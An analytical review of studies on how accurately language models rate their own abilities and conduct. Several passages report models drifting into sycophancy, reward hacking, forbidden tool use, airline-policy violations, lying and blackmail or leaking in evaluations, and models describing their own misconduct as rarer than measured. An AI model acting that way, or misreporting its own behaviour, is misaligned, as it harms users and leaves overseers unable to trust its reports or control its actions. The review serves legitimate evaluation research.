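A refusal to answer is evidence of underestimation only if the model could have answered. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) tested this by repeating questions to which models had replied "Unknown", this time without that option. The models then got about 66% right, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

The paper concludes that the models were able to answer. With the same correction for guessing, however, they knew roughly 32% of the answers, so most of their refusals may have been justified. When the models were asked to explain their refusals, 94.6% to 100% of their explanations were that the question was unanswerable, rather than that the model was incapable of answering it. These explanations were wrong about the questions, but they are weak evidence that the models rate their own abilities low.

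A prompt can also encourage refusals. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), models answered 1,000 multiple-choice questions after a warning that some might have no correct option, although all of them did. A model that believed the warning had a good reason to abstain. The analysis relates abstention to the model's confidence and the question's difficulty:

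P(abstain) = σ(β₀ + β₁ × confidence + β₂ × difficulty)

The function σ converts the sum into a probability. The weight β₁ is the effect of confidence, and β₀ reflects how readily the model abstains in general. Two models with the same confidence can therefore abstain at different rates. A researcher who measures confidence separately can tell whether a model abstains because its confidence is low or because its threshold for answering is high. *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, an interim research report, explains differences between frontier models partly by such thresholds, which interact with the format of the question.

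Models' estimates of their own speed are a better example of underestimation, because the prediction and the result are both in seconds. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (2026) compared how long models predicted they would take on a task with how long they took. The median estimates of GPT-5 and GPT-4o were four to six times the actual duration. They predicted tens of seconds or minutes for tasks that took less than ten seconds. The small model OLMo3-7B also underestimated its speed on easy tasks, where its estimates were 1.79 times the actual duration, but it overestimated its speed on very hard tasks, where its estimates were only 0.39 times the actual duration.

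One possible explanation is that models give the time a person would need. *AgentTime* (2026) tested this by also asking models how long the same tasks would take a skilled human. The estimates for a human were about four times as long as the model's estimates for itself with Anthropic's Fable 5, and about three times as long with OpenAI's Sol. These newer models evidently do not just repeat human times, although they could still start from a human time and shorten it by too little.

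### Estimates of general capability

Variengien's *LLMs don't know who they are* (5 December 2026) reported that recent models also underestimate their general capability. Variengien asked them to estimate their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into a single scale. Epoch AI sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150 (*Epoch Capabilities Index*). Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reported higher scores for more recent models, with GPT-6 Astra at 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 at 164.

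Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest public models, and Claude Haiku 5.5, from Anthropic's smallest tier, gave themselves similar scores. Small differences on this index can matter a lot, because when Epoch AI launched it, a five-point gain corresponded roughly to a doubling in the length of the tasks that models could complete, as measured by the research organisation METR. By that rule, a model that scored 165 but put itself at 150 would be understating the length of the tasks it could complete by a factor of about eight.

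However, the models may have been wrong about which model they were rather than about their abilities. Variengien found that, without a system prompt, models recognised their family, such as Claude or ChatGPT, but not their tier or version. A model that mistakes itself for an older one will give too low a score even if it knows the index well. A model could also give a wrong score because it knows little about the index, whose values have meaning only in comparison with other models.

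Variengien then gave the models access to the web and coding tools so that they could test themselves. Their estimates barely changed, and most of the changes came from models that worked out their training cutoff and inferred that they were released after it, which is again information about identity. In *LADDER*, Yin, Liang and colleagues (2026) similarly found, under more controlled conditions, that models could accurately repeat performance figures they had been given but had difficulty forming reliable self-assessments from their experience of a task.

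Variengien suggests, only as a belief, that models' views of themselves may come more from what they have read about earlier models than from their own behaviour. Variengien is the post's only author and calls its findings "quick experimental results". They are a reason to run a larger study, preferably one that tells each model exactly which model it is.

### Why forecasts of success are different

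Barkan and colleagues found that every model they tested overestimated its success at short coding problems. Whether a model overestimates or underestimates itself depends partly on task difficulty. In *Beyond Confidence*, all 12 models were more overconfident on hard tasks than on standard ones. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's confidence was 2.5 points below its accuracy on the standard tasks and 19.6 points above it on the hard ones, but the other 11 models were overconfident even on the standard tasks. Easier tasks usually reduce overconfidence without producing underconfidence, although *Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* suggests that stronger code models may be underconfident.

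Difficulty does not explain the pattern within FinDendro. Share prices were harder for GPT-5 than the other facts on average, so the hard-easy effect would predict more overclaiming on them, but GPT-5 denied the most knowledge there. It may have done so because exact figures seem unlikely to be remembered, but Qian and colleagues did not test this.

Another difference is how much the model knows about the task. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), models predicted how they would behave in evaluations. Their predictions correlated with their behaviour at .04 when they saw only an abstract description and at .24 when they saw the exact questions. Variengien's request for a single capability score is closer to the abstract description, so one would expect inaccurate answers. But the correlations don't explain why the answers were too low. None of these studies asked the same models for both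 a general capability score and forecasts on individual tasks.

A model's self-rating may also depend on whether the question is about its memory or its chances of being correct. FinDendro's prediction prompts replaced "I know this value" with "I already know the outcome". Claims of knowledge rose from 20% to 33% for GPT-4o and from 48% to 63% for Llama, but hardly changed for GPT-5. Both phrases refer to memory. A direct test would ask both whether the model knows the value and how likely its chosen value is to be correct. The two answers can differ, as when Ghosh and colleagues' models passed on questions despite stating high confidence. If GPT-5 gave an average probability of about 75% for the facts from before its knowledge cutoff that it denied knowing, its denials would reflect a strict use of the word "know". If it gave 30%, it would be underestimating itself by 45 points.

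## Do models describe their conduct as better than it is?

Models seldom rate their conduct on the same scale that researchers use to measure it. A model may rate its agreement with a statement about generosity as 6 out of 7, while researchers measure how often it picks the generous option. To compare the two, they have to decide what percentage a 6 stands for.

The researcher also has to know whether a higher or lower self-rating is more flattering. A higher test score is always better, but a model that refuses many requests may be prudent or merely unhelpful. Altruism is simpler because most people regard it as a virtue.

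### Claims of altruism

*Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (Andric, 2025) compared what 24 models said about their altruism with the choices they made. The models came from nine providers and included GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

To measure conduct, Andric asked each model to advise a friend in 17 scenarios, each presented three times, with one selfish and one unselfish option. For example, the friend has $100 and can keep or donate all of it, or has a free Saturday and can relax or help a neighbour move. The prompts allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. A pilot version included a balanced third option, but every model chose it every time.

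For the self-ratings, the models rated their agreement with 15 statements from 1 to 7. One statement was that the model usually encourages users to do small favours that help someone else a lot. Three statements described selfish tendencies, so Andric reversed their scores. The average score then became a percentage:

self-rating = (average score − 1) / 6

Self-ratings from 1 to 7 convert linearly to percentages from 0% to 100%. The models' average self-rating was 5.65, or 77.5%, but they chose the unselfish option only 65.6% of the time, an average gap of 11.9 points (95% interval 7.1 to 16.7). Andric counted self-ratings within five points of the measured rate as accurate. By that standard, 18 models had inflated self-ratings, five had accurate ones and one, Llama 3.1 8B, had a deflated one. Grok 4 Fast had the largest gap, with a self-rating of 89% and unselfish choices 56% of the time.

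### How far the result depends on the conversion

One step on the seven-point scale equals 16.7 percentage points, so the average gap is about 0.7 of a step. Small differences in how models use the scale could therefore create or remove the gap.

The wording of the statements can make an accurate self-rating look inflated. A model that encourages small favours 80% of the time can truthfully give a 7 to the statement that it "usually" does so, but the formula converts that 7 into a claim of 100%. A model could also fully agree with the statement that it "sometimes" recommends giving up enjoyable opportunities to do more good for others if it did so one time in five.

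Suppose full agreement means choosing unselfishly 85% of the time instead of 100%, and the rest of the scale shrinks in proportion. The average self-rating then falls to 65.9%, almost exactly the measured rate. Nine models still overrate their altruism by Andric's five-point rule, but seven or eight now underrate it. The study gives no reason to prefer either figure, so the average gap is weak evidence that models in general overrate their altruism.

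The evidence about particular models is stronger. Even with the 85% conversion, Grok 4 Fast and Mistral Nemo overrate themselves by almost 20 points. No single conversion can make every model's self-rating accurate, because Grok 4 Fast rated itself higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet did (89% against 81%) but made far fewer unselfish choices (56% against 85%). If one of these two self-ratings is accurate, the other is off by at least 29 points, with either Grok's too high or Claude's too low. This assumes that the two models use the scale in the same way, but not that a given score stands for any particular share of unselfish choices.

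A habit of agreeing with statements could also produce much of the average gap. Andric mentions this habit as one possible explanation. Twelve of the 15 statements are scored normally and three are reversed, so raising every answer by one step would raise the average score by (12 − 3)/15 = 0.6 steps, or 10 percentage points. An equal number of normal and reversed statements would have cancelled out this effect.

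### What the choices measure

The 65.6% rate of unselfish choices depends on the scenarios as much as the 77.5% depends on the questionnaire. In one scenario, a stranger is drowning and the options are to wait for help or swim out. A model that advises waiting is scored as selfish, even if its reason is that an untrained rescuer may drown too. Replacing a few such dilemmas with easier ones would raise the rate and shrink the gap.

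With only 17 scenarios, a single model's rate has a standard error of about 11.5 points when used to estimate how the model would choose in other scenarios of the same kind. Asking each question three times does little to reduce this error. A five-point limit is therefore too narrow to sort individual models into accurate and inaccurate. The 95% interval for the average gap doesn't include this uncertainty, because it reflects differences between models, and all of them faced the same scenarios.

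The final task also lacked a middle option, so the models had no chance to suggest cooperative, mutually beneficial solutions to conflicts. One questionnaire statement is that the model tends to do this, and the pilot suggests that the models do roughly that when they can.

Andric also lists the advice framing as a limitation, because recommending altruism to a friend differs from being altruistic. This is less of a problem than it seems, since about two thirds of the questionnaire statements also concern the model's advice or how it weighs users' interests.

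The models that claimed more altruism may have shown slightly more of it. The correlation was .36, but with 24 models the 95% interval ran from −.04 to .66. Andric recommends that future evaluations ask models to predict their own behaviour. Here, a researcher could have asked each model in how many of the 17 scenarios it would recommend the unselfish option, and no conversion would have been needed.

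### A questionnaire written for language models

Altruism questionnaires and most personality tests that researchers give to models come from research on people. A poor match between a model's answers and its conduct might therefore only mean that the human concepts don't fit models. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* tested this possibility with 300 new items about chatbot behavior, such as adding unrequested disclaimers or refusing harmless requests. The 25 models answered each item 30 times.

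A statistical analysis of the answers to 240 of the items produced five factors, or groups of items on which models' answers vary together:

- Responsiveness is adapting to the user and engaging with the request.
- Deference is staying within the request and withholding one's own judgement.
- Boldness is being original, confident and opinionated.
- Guardedness is treating unclear requests with caution or refusing them.
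- Verbosity is adding disclaimers, introductions and offers of further help.

The models also replied to 20 ordinary user messages, five times each. A panel of 151 people rated 300 of these replies on the five factors, and three AI judges rated all 2,500. The table shows how the resulting scores correlated across the 25 models.

| Factor | Self-rating and human ratings | Self-rating and AI judges | Human ratings and AI judges |
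|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | .18 | .53 | .59 |
| Deference | −.10 | .14 | .25 |
| Boldness | .10 | −.11 | .55 |
| Guardedness | −.14 | −.11 | .63 |
| Verbosity | .40 | .20 | .53 |

The average correlation between self-ratings and human ratings was .09. Even the correlation for verbosity is uncertain, with a 95% interval from −.18 to .70.

Disagreement among the human raters can't explain all of these low figures. Guardedness had the most reliable human ratings of the five factors, and people and AI judges largely agreed about which models were guarded. But the models' ratings of their own guardedness were unrelated to either group's ratings.

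The responsiveness results suggest caution in choosing a criterion. AI judges' ratings alone would suggest that models describe their responsiveness fairly well, but human ratings give little support for that. The difference between the two correlations was just significant (p = .04), in a single test without correction for the other factors.

The study also examined nine models more closely, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek R1, and found that their self-ratings were unrelated or inversely related to human ratings on every factor except verbosity. Llama 4 Maverick rated itself 0.3 standard deviations less guarded than the average model, but people rated it 1.9 standard deviations more guarded than average. Claude Opus 4.6 rated itself 2 standard deviations below average for guardedness, while people rated it 0.3 above. These errors flattered the models, but Qwen 3.5 underrated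 its responsiveness, which it described as about average and people placed 1.1 standard deviations above average.

The questionnaire may be partly at fault. Its scoring key gives a model a higher responsiveness score for disagreeing with each of 29 statements, including both that it treats instructions as a starting point and that it follows them exactly as stated. A model that tends to agree with any statement would therefore score low on responsiveness, however it treats users. The items for each of the other factors are also all scored in one direction. The study reports only small differences between answers to items originally written in opposite directions, which is some evidence against this explanation. But a second format, in which models chose among four responses to a scenario, ranked the models in an order unrelated to the questionnaire's (average correlation −.07). If two measures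 of the same tendencies produce such different rankings, at least one ranking must also differ from how the models behave.

### Why a missing correlation is not inflation

Correlations cannot reveal a bias that all models share, and a poor correlation can occur without any average bias. Suppose three models refuse 10%, 20% and 30% of harmless requests but predict rates of 30%, 10% and 20%, respectively. The correlation between predicted and actual rates is −.5, but both average 20%, so there is no average bias.

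The 25-model study's comparisons of individual models would also miss a bias that all the models share. The study converts self-ratings and human ratings separately into standard deviations from the group average, so the average gap between the two is always zero, even if every model rates itself too highly.

Going back to the raw scores would not solve the problem, because the models' self-ratings and the human ratings measure different things. All 25 models scored below 2 out of 5 on deference, but these scores don't necessarily mean that the models overstated their independence. A model gets a low deference score by agreeing with 26 statements, many of which describe sensible habits, such as matching the length of a reply to the complexity of the question. The human raters judged whether a reply deferred to the user instead of offering a judgement. Although both scales run from 1 to 5,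 the same score on each doesn't represent the same level of deference.

For most of these factors, it is also unclear whether a higher or lower rating is more flattering. Claude Opus 4.6 underrated its guardedness, which is flattering if guardedness means needless refusals but unflattering if it means sensible caution.

### Models that learned to behave badly

Natural differences in conduct between models can be small and hard to measure, so another approach is to change a model's conduct deliberately and see whether its self-rating changes too. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff, 2026) used this approach with three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The researchers trained some copies on 800 trivia questions with wrong answers and others on 6,000 programming tasks with insecure code. Such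 training can make a model harmful in unrelated areas, an effect called emergent misalignment. The researchers then retrained the same copies on correct answers or secure code.

To score conduct, the researchers gave each model 320 prompts designed to provoke insults, prejudice or dangerous advice. The models also rated themselves as harmless or harmful in four ways: they chose one of the two words, gave a number from 0 to 10, rated statements from 1 to 5, and followed a rule under which harmless agents answer in one language and harmful agents in another. The table gives the averages across the three model sizes, from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful).

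| Version | Harmful conduct | Self-rated harmfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| After wrong trivia answers | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| After retraining on correct answers | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| After insecure code | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| After retraining on secure code | 0.24 | 0.23 |

On average, models rated themselves as more harmful when their conduct got worse and less harmful when it improved. Across all 15 versions, the rank correlation between self-ratings and conduct was .79, a much closer agreement than in the altruism or questionnaire studies. This also rules out the idea that models describe themselves as harmless whatever they do.

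Some self-ratings matched conduct poorly, however, which the averages don't show. After training on insecure code, the full-size model rated itself as more harmful than its conduct score indicated (0.59 against 0.41), while GPT-4.1 mini rated itself as much less harmful (0.24 against 0.56). Retraining then improved GPT-4.1 mini's conduct, lowering its score from 0.56 to 0.32, but its self-rated harmfulness rose from 0.24 to 0.31.

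The retrained trivia models seem to show inflation, because their self-rating is 29 points lower than their conduct score. But the two numbers measure different things. Vaugrante and colleagues collected ten replies to each prompt and counted only the most harmful one. Suppose that each reply has an independent 10% chance of being fully harmful and is otherwise harmless. At least one of the ten will then be harmful for

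1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

of the prompts. A model that truthfully described one in ten of its replies as harmful would appear to understate the harm by 55 points. The rise and fall of each measure is informative without a common scale, but the distance between them is not.

### Whether the self-ratings follow conduct

Training can change a model's self-ratings without the model having any knowledge of its conduct. Vaugrante and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have just learned to describe themselves as misaligned. The trivia models had also learned to give wrong answers, so they may have called themselves "harmful" because that is the wrong answer for a normally harmless chatbot. Researchers could check this by asking these models two-choice questions about other things, such as whether ice is hot or cold, and seeing whether they pick the wrong word there too.

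This explanation fits the code models less well, since they were not trained on false answers to questions. But they often produced irrelevant output, such as programming instructions. The researchers scored ambiguous answers as 0.5 in two of the four formats, and a model that picked at random would also average 0.5. Confusion alone could therefore raise a self-rating from 0.02 towards 0.36, but it could not explain the trivia models' 0.62, which is above 0.5.

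Even if the self-ratings do reflect conduct, models may report large changes much more easily than small ones. Training on wrong trivia answers raised the harmfulness score by 64 points, while the three original models differed by about one point. Much of the .79 correlation comes from similarly large differences between groups of models. The published averages give a rank correlation of about .4 within the six retrained versions and about .8 within the six harmful versions, but neither group is large enough to give a reliable figure.

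The training also changed many things at once. The same models described themselves as more evil, dishonest and unhelpful, so a general sense of being a bad assistant could have produced the result on its own. Estimating how often a model gives in to a user's objections, or whether it is slightly more guarded than a rival, would require more specific information. The study is good evidence that self-ratings can reveal a drastic change for the worse, but weak evidence that they can distinguish between ordinary models.

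### Results by kind of conduct

The best evidence that models overrate their conduct concerns harmful behaviour. In *Strangers to Themselves*, models predicted how often they would behave harmfully, and their predictions were an average of 19 points below the measured rates. The predictions were also rates, so the two could be compared directly. For altruism, a few models appear to overrate themselves by a wide margin, but the average gap depends on how much altruistic behaviour full agreement with a statement represents.

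Models' self-ratings of guardedness, boldness, deference and responsiveness disagree with observers' ratings, but there is no measured inflation. The same is true of implicit bias. Kocielnik and colleagues found that stronger intentions to avoid bias went with more biased answers, which is troubling but doesn't show how much bias the models failed to admit.

None of these studies measured the gap for everyday habits that are easy to count, such as refusing harmless requests, adding disclaimers or offering further help. The 25-model study did count two of these in the models' replies, and self-rated verbosity correlated .26 with disclaimers and .35 with offers of further help. But the models only rated their agreement with general statements, so they gave no predicted counts to compare with the actual ones.

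## Is the gap about the model itself or about AI systems in general?

A model that underestimates its own misconduct may also underestimate other models' misconduct. Suppose a chatbot predicts that it will drop a correct answer 5% of the time when a user objects, but it does so 30% of the time. If it would also have predicted 5% for any other chatbot, the gap comes from a general error about how chatbots respond to pressure and isn't evidence of a favourable view of itself.

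Researchers can check for this with a generic-subject control, which asks the same question about AI systems in general instead of "you". If S is the model's prediction for itself, G its prediction for AI systems in general and T its own measured rate, then

S − T = (G − T) + (S − G)

The first bracket is the model's error when asked about AI in general. The second is the change in its answer when the question is about "you" instead. If the chatbot predicts 20% for chatbots in general, its gap of −25 points consists of −10 points of general error and −15 points specific to itself. For a single model, the general error also includes any real difference between that model and others, but these differences tend to cancel out when averaged over many models.

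### Predicting behaviour in nine evaluations

Phil Blandfort and Urja Pawar used this control in *Strangers to Themselves*, published in September 2026. They tested nine models from six developers. They ran Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro with and without reasoning, for 12 entries in total. The other six models were smaller, such as Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-5.4 nano.

| Evaluation | What the researchers measured |
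|---|---|
| Sycophancy | How often the model drops a correct answer after the user disagrees |
| Reward hacking | How often it picks an exam answer that it believes is wrong but that earns more points |
| Policy violations | How often, as an airline's customer-service agent, it makes a change that the airline's rules forbid |
| Hand-offs | How often the same agent passes the customer to a human |
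| Forbidden tools | How often it uses a prohibited tool under growing pressure |
| Lying | How often it contradicts its own beliefs under pressure |
| Agentic misalignment | How often it resorts to blackmail, leaks information or lets someone die in scenarios that threaten its goals |
| Demographic bias | How much an applicant's demographic group changes its decisions on loans, jobs and similar matters |
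| Knowledge | How often it answers exam questions correctly |

Each evaluation measures a separate rate for each of several conditions. For sycophancy, each condition is an exam subject, with a rate based on 20 questions. The researchers described the situation to the model and asked in how many of 100 such cases it would change its answer. They correlated the predicted and measured rates across subjects. A high correlation would mean that the model can predict on which subjects it is most likely to change its answer, even if all its predictions are too low. Models that gave the same prediction for every subject scored zero, including Llama 3.3 70B, which predicted that it would never change its answer.

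Blandfort and Pawar used some of the conditions to choose the wording of their prompts. They wrote down their main claims, then tested them once on conditions they had held back.

### Noise ceilings

Even a model with perfect self-knowledge would not reach a correlation of 1, because luck affects the measured rates. Suppose a model gives in 30% of the time on average, and its true rate varies between subjects with a standard deviation of 10 points. With 20 questions per subject, the standard error of each measured rate is

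√(0.3 × 0.7 / 20) ≈ 0.10

or about 10 points. Roughly half of the variation in the measured rates is then luck, so their reliability is about 0.49. The highest correlation that a perfect predictor can expect is the square root of the reliability, here about .70. This is the noise ceiling.

*Strangers to Themselves* estimates a ceiling for each combination of model and evaluation by simulating repeated measurements. It excludes 15 of the 108 combinations: nine in which the model never showed the behaviour and six in which the reliability was below 0.5. The invented example would just have missed that threshold. In the remaining 93, predictions from a description alone reached 0% of the ceiling at the median, and predictions from the exact test questions reached 27%. Measurement noise therefore explains only a small part of the models' poor results.

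Low correlations could also arise because there is little about any particular model to know. If all models find the same subjects hard, a model can predict its own results from general knowledge, and self-knowledge has nothing to add. Blandfort and Pawar estimate the share of reliable variation that is specific to a model as

1 − (r / c)²

where r is the correlation between the model's rates and the average rates of the other models, and c is the noise ceiling. If r is .60 and c is .80, for example, the share is 44%. It was only about 4% for knowledge and 10% for reward hacking, but as much as 97% for the airline agent's policy violations. A failure to predict policy violations is therefore more revealing, although that evaluation had only seven conditions in the final test.

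### Predictions that fit other models equally well

The table shows the average correlation between various predictions and a model's measured behaviour.

| Prediction | From a description | With the exact test questions |
|---|---|---|
| The model's prediction for itself | .04 | .24 |
| Its prediction for capable AI agents in general | .16 | .28 |
| The average of other models' predictions for themselves | .10 | .35 |

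The models predicted their own behavior better when they saw the exact questions, but their predictions for AI agents in general were at least as accurate. Predictions about "you" were 0.03 behind those about AI agents in general, with a 95% interval from 0.10 behind to 0.03 ahead, so any advantage from asking about the model itself is likely to be small. The result is clearest for evaluations made up of short exchanges, because on longer tasks the models saw only the opening situation and may not have foreseen how it would develop.

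The figure of .35 is the most surprising, because those other models were not predicting this model's behaviour. Averaging gives them some advantage, since the errors in individual predictions partly cancel out. A fairer comparison checks one model's predictions about itself against the behaviour of each model in turn. These predictions correlated .27 with that model's own behaviour and .25 with the behaviour of the others. In the preliminary data, models had predicted themselves noticeably better than others on forbidden tools and knowledge, but that advantage did not reappear in the final test.

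The researchers also had the six smaller models predict one another's knowledge scores by name. On average, the models predicted their own scores about as well as they predicted the others' (correlations of .16 and .15). All five other models predicted Llama 3.3 70B's strong and weak subjects better than it did itself, with correlations of .29 to .50 compared with its own .07.

Records of past results were useful for predicting models' behaviour, but here too a model had no advantage in interpreting its own. When a model was given its own measured rates on other conditions, its predictions correlated .19 with its behaviour, while Claude Sonnet 4's predictions from the same records correlated .28. Claude may be a better forecaster than some of the other models, so Blandfort and Pawar also had the smaller models read one another's records. These models predicted about equally well from their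 own records (.24) and from those of other models (.25).

The models may have a trace of self-knowledge. After the researchers removed what the other models' behaviour could predict, self-predictions based on the exact questions still correlated with behaviour at .12 (95% interval .05 to .20). They point out that this could also come from interpreting the questions well in ways that the other models' average doesn't capture.

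The generic-subject control has a weakness too, because a model asked about others may draw on its own reactions. When models saw the exact knowledge questions and predicted how another named model would do, their predictions fitted their own scores (.28) better than the other model's (.21). So a prediction about AI agents in general may contain some information about the model making it. This could help explain why the control does so well, but not why models' predictions about themselves fit other models almost as well as they fit the models making them.

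Larger models were not clearly better at predicting themselves. On four evaluations with short exchanges, correlations for self-predictions were only 0.02 higher for the frontier models than for the smaller ones. The interval for this difference runs from −0.12 to +0.17, so a moderate improvement is possible. The study also tested reasoning only at low effort.

### Lower predictions for "you"

These correlations show that when models describe themselves, they mostly describe AI assistants in general. The correlations don't show whether those descriptions are flattering. In *Strangers to Themselves*, the level of the predictions did depend on whether the question was about "you".

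The average understatement of 19 points covers all nine evaluations, including knowledge, where a low prediction is unflattering. For the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, the gap splits as follows, in percentage points, based on the published averages.

| Evaluation | Gap for "you" (S − T) | Gap for AI agents in general (G − T) | Difference (S − G) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | −8 | +5 | −13 |
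| Reward hacking | −2 | +31 | −32 |
| Policy violations | −12 | −5 | −6 |
| Forbidden tools | −42 | −35 | −6 |
| Lying | −34 | −19 | −14 |
| Agentic misalignment | −33 | −17 | −17 |
| Average | −22 | −7 | −15 |

(Some differences are a point off because of rounding.)

About a third of the average gap also appears when the question is about AI agents in general. The other 15 points (95% interval 11 to 19) come from asking about "you".

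The difference isolates the self better than the ordinary gap does because the measured rate drops out of it:

(S − T) − (G − T) = S − G

A model may underestimate from a short description how hard a scenario will push it towards blackmail, or the scoring may count harmless replies as harmful. Either problem would widen the ordinary gap, but it would affect the gaps for both predictions equally, so it cancels out of the difference between them. If models recognise that they are being tested and behave better than usual, which the researchers could not rule out, that effect cancels out too.

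However, the difference between the two predictions does not show which one is wrong. On reward hacking, the models' predictions for themselves were almost correct, and the 32-point difference arose because they expected far too much cheating from AI agents in general. Without that evaluation, the average difference would fall from 15 points to 11. On forbidden tools, models greatly underestimated the problem both for themselves and for AI agents in general, and naming the model added only six points to a gap of 35.

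The results were more consistent across evaluations when the models could see the exact test questions. Asking about "you" rather than AI agents in general lowered the predictions by 9 points on average (95% interval 7 to 12), and by between 5 and 15 points on each of the six evaluations. On lying, the models overestimated their own rate by 15 points and that of AI agents in general by 28. They therefore rated themselves more harshly than their measured behaviour justified, but still more favourably than they rated agents in general.

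On knowledge, asking about the model itself raised the predicted score by 7 points instead of lowering it. Models' measured scores were 8 points higher than they had predicted for themselves from a description, and 15 points higher than they had predicted for AI agents in general. A simpler explanation for the other results would be that models give lower numbers whenever a question is about them, but that should have lowered their predicted knowledge scores too.

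The results for hand-offs are harder to interpret because passing a customer to a human is often the right thing to do. Asking about "you" still lowered the predicted rate by 27 points, more than for any harmful behaviour except reward hacking. The lower prediction may be flattering, since an agent that rarely needs help can seem more capable. It could also reflect a general reluctance to predict any departure from the normal course of a task. The study can't fully separate these explanations because it has only one evaluation in which a high rate is clearly good.

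Blandfort and Pawar added the comparison of levels after opening the test data, and they call it descriptive. They had claimed in advance only that models' predictions for themselves would not be too high on average in any evaluation, and that claim held. The interval for the 15-point difference is far from zero, but researchers who choose an analysis after seeing the results can more easily pick one that happens to look striking. Replicating the difference on new evaluations would make the finding much more secure.

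The difference also resembles a better-than-average rating, and is ambiguous in the same way, because these models may really behave better than AI agents in general, whose true rates nobody has measured. That would justify some of the difference but not the whole gap, since the models also predicted lower rates for themselves than were measured.

### Statements of policy and estimates of frequency

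The two questions differed in wording as well as subject. The question about AI agents in general had an extra introduction and asked how many of 100 agents would act in a certain way. To check whether this mattered, Blandfort and Pawar gave the six smaller models several versions of the prompt that varied the wording of the description separately from the subject of the final question.

When only the subject changed, 72% of the answers about "you" were exactly zero, compared with 49% of those about a typical AI assistant. The shares were 75% and 54% in another version, where the whole description was in the third person and "you" appeared only in the final question, if at all. The extra introduction therefore does not explain why models so often predict that they will never misbehave.

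The answers suggested another explanation. When asked what they would do, models often stated a policy, such as "I would not", and gave a rate of zero. When asked about AI assistants in general, the same models estimated a frequency from their information about how such systems behave. One model reasoned that a typical assistant gives a lot of weight to a confident user, and predicted that the assistant would always give in. Answering zero to express an intention is still a bad forecast, but it isn't quite the same as believing that one never fails.

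Someone who wants to know how a model is likely to misbehave loses little by asking it about AI agents in general instead of about itself. The predictions about AI agents in general ranked the conditions at least as well and were much less biased on average, but they were no more accurate in individual cases. For predictions made from a description, the typical error was 27 points when the question was about AI agents in general and 25 points when it was about "you".

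### Training a model on its own record

If models lack self-knowledge because their training doesn't provide it, researchers might be able to add it. Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned four models on records of the models' own answers to yes-or-no questions about behaviour. They wanted each model to predict its tendency to say yes, which is how much more often it endorses a behaviour when the endorsing answer is "yes" than when it is "no". This tendency differs a lot between models, so general knowledge of AI assistants is little help in predicting it.

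After training, the researchers measured the tendency again on 40 categories of question that they had left out of the training data.

| Model | Correlation before training | After training, with new behaviour | After training, with old behaviour | Average change in behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | .46 | .93 | .74 | 27 points |
| Gemma 4 31B | .76 | .95 | .94 | 5 points |
| Qwen2.5 72B | .76 | .85 | .95 | 12 points |
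| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −.17 | .72 | .71 | 4 points |

All four models became better at predicting their own behaviour, but the training also changed that behaviour. Qwen's predictions matched its old behaviour better than its new behaviour, so a researcher who checked them only against the training record would have overestimated its self-knowledge. Llama's behaviour changed the most, and its predictions matched the new behaviour better than the old behaviour it had been trained to predict. The training seems to have changed Llama's behaviour and its self-description together.

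This is a problem for anyone trying to close a gap by training, because the new record of behaviour differs from the old one, and training on the new record may change the behaviour again. Gemma came close to a stable result after one round because its behaviour hardly changed.

The improvement was also narrow, with no consistent gains on sycophancy or knowledge. On demographic bias, the correlation between self-predictions and behaviour rose by between .04 and .41, but three of the four models also became more similar to other models, which made them easier to predict without self-knowledge. After allowing for such changes, the researchers still found gains of .07 to .29.

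A different kind of training taught models to predict features of their next reply to a single prompt, such as its second word. Llama's accuracy on this task rose from 46% to 74%, but its ability to predict how often it would behave in certain ways barely changed (.18 before and .19 after). A model can learn to predict a single answer without learning its general tendencies, so claims about self-knowledge based on single answers may not apply to self-ratings of conduct.

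### Preferring one's own work

Models also evaluate finished work and may favour their own. This preference is a difference between the ratings of two pieces of work, whereas a self-rating gap is a difference between one rating and a criterion. If two models each write programs that work 60% of the time, and one gives its own programs a 50% chance of working and the other's 40%, it prefers its own but underrates both. If it instead gives every program a 90% chance, it has no preference but overrates its own work by 30 points.

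A self-rating also differs from a preference in that it is about the model rather than a text or a piece of code. The model may not know who produced the work it is judging, and may favour its own only because the style is familiar or because it misses mistakes that it also missed when producing the work.

Kaddour and colleagues tested whether such favouritism could explain their coding agents' overconfidence. They compared each model's ratings of its own patches, or code changes, with its ratings of patches from another developer's model. GPT-5.2 Codex rated its own patches 23 points higher (p = 0.001), but Gemini 3 Pro rated GPT's patches 19 points higher than its own.

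Both judges therefore favoured GPT's patches, which was partly justified. GPT's success rate was 13 points higher than Gemini's, so an accurate judge would have rated GPT's patches 13 points higher on average. If the two judges' ratings differed only because each added the same bonus to its own patches, that bonus would be half the difference between 23 and 19, or two points. The 23-point gap is therefore weak evidence that GPT favours its own work.

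Gemini's result also shows how separate the two measures are. It greatly overestimated the success of its own patches but preferred a competitor's.

Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports that Jinming Yang and colleagues tested 20 models and found that advanced capability did not reduce self-preference and could make it worse.

A stronger test of favouritism would ask a model to compare its own work with human work that is clearly better. Epoch AI's tasks would suit this. Its staff test models on the organisation's own work, such as planning research projects and designing charts, and grade the results against the standard they expect of employees. In one example from *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), Claude Fable 5.1 was asked for a graphic in Epoch AI's style and produced a chart cluttered with too much information, while a human designer made a clean and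 simple one. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), published in November, reported that none of six models met the employee standard.

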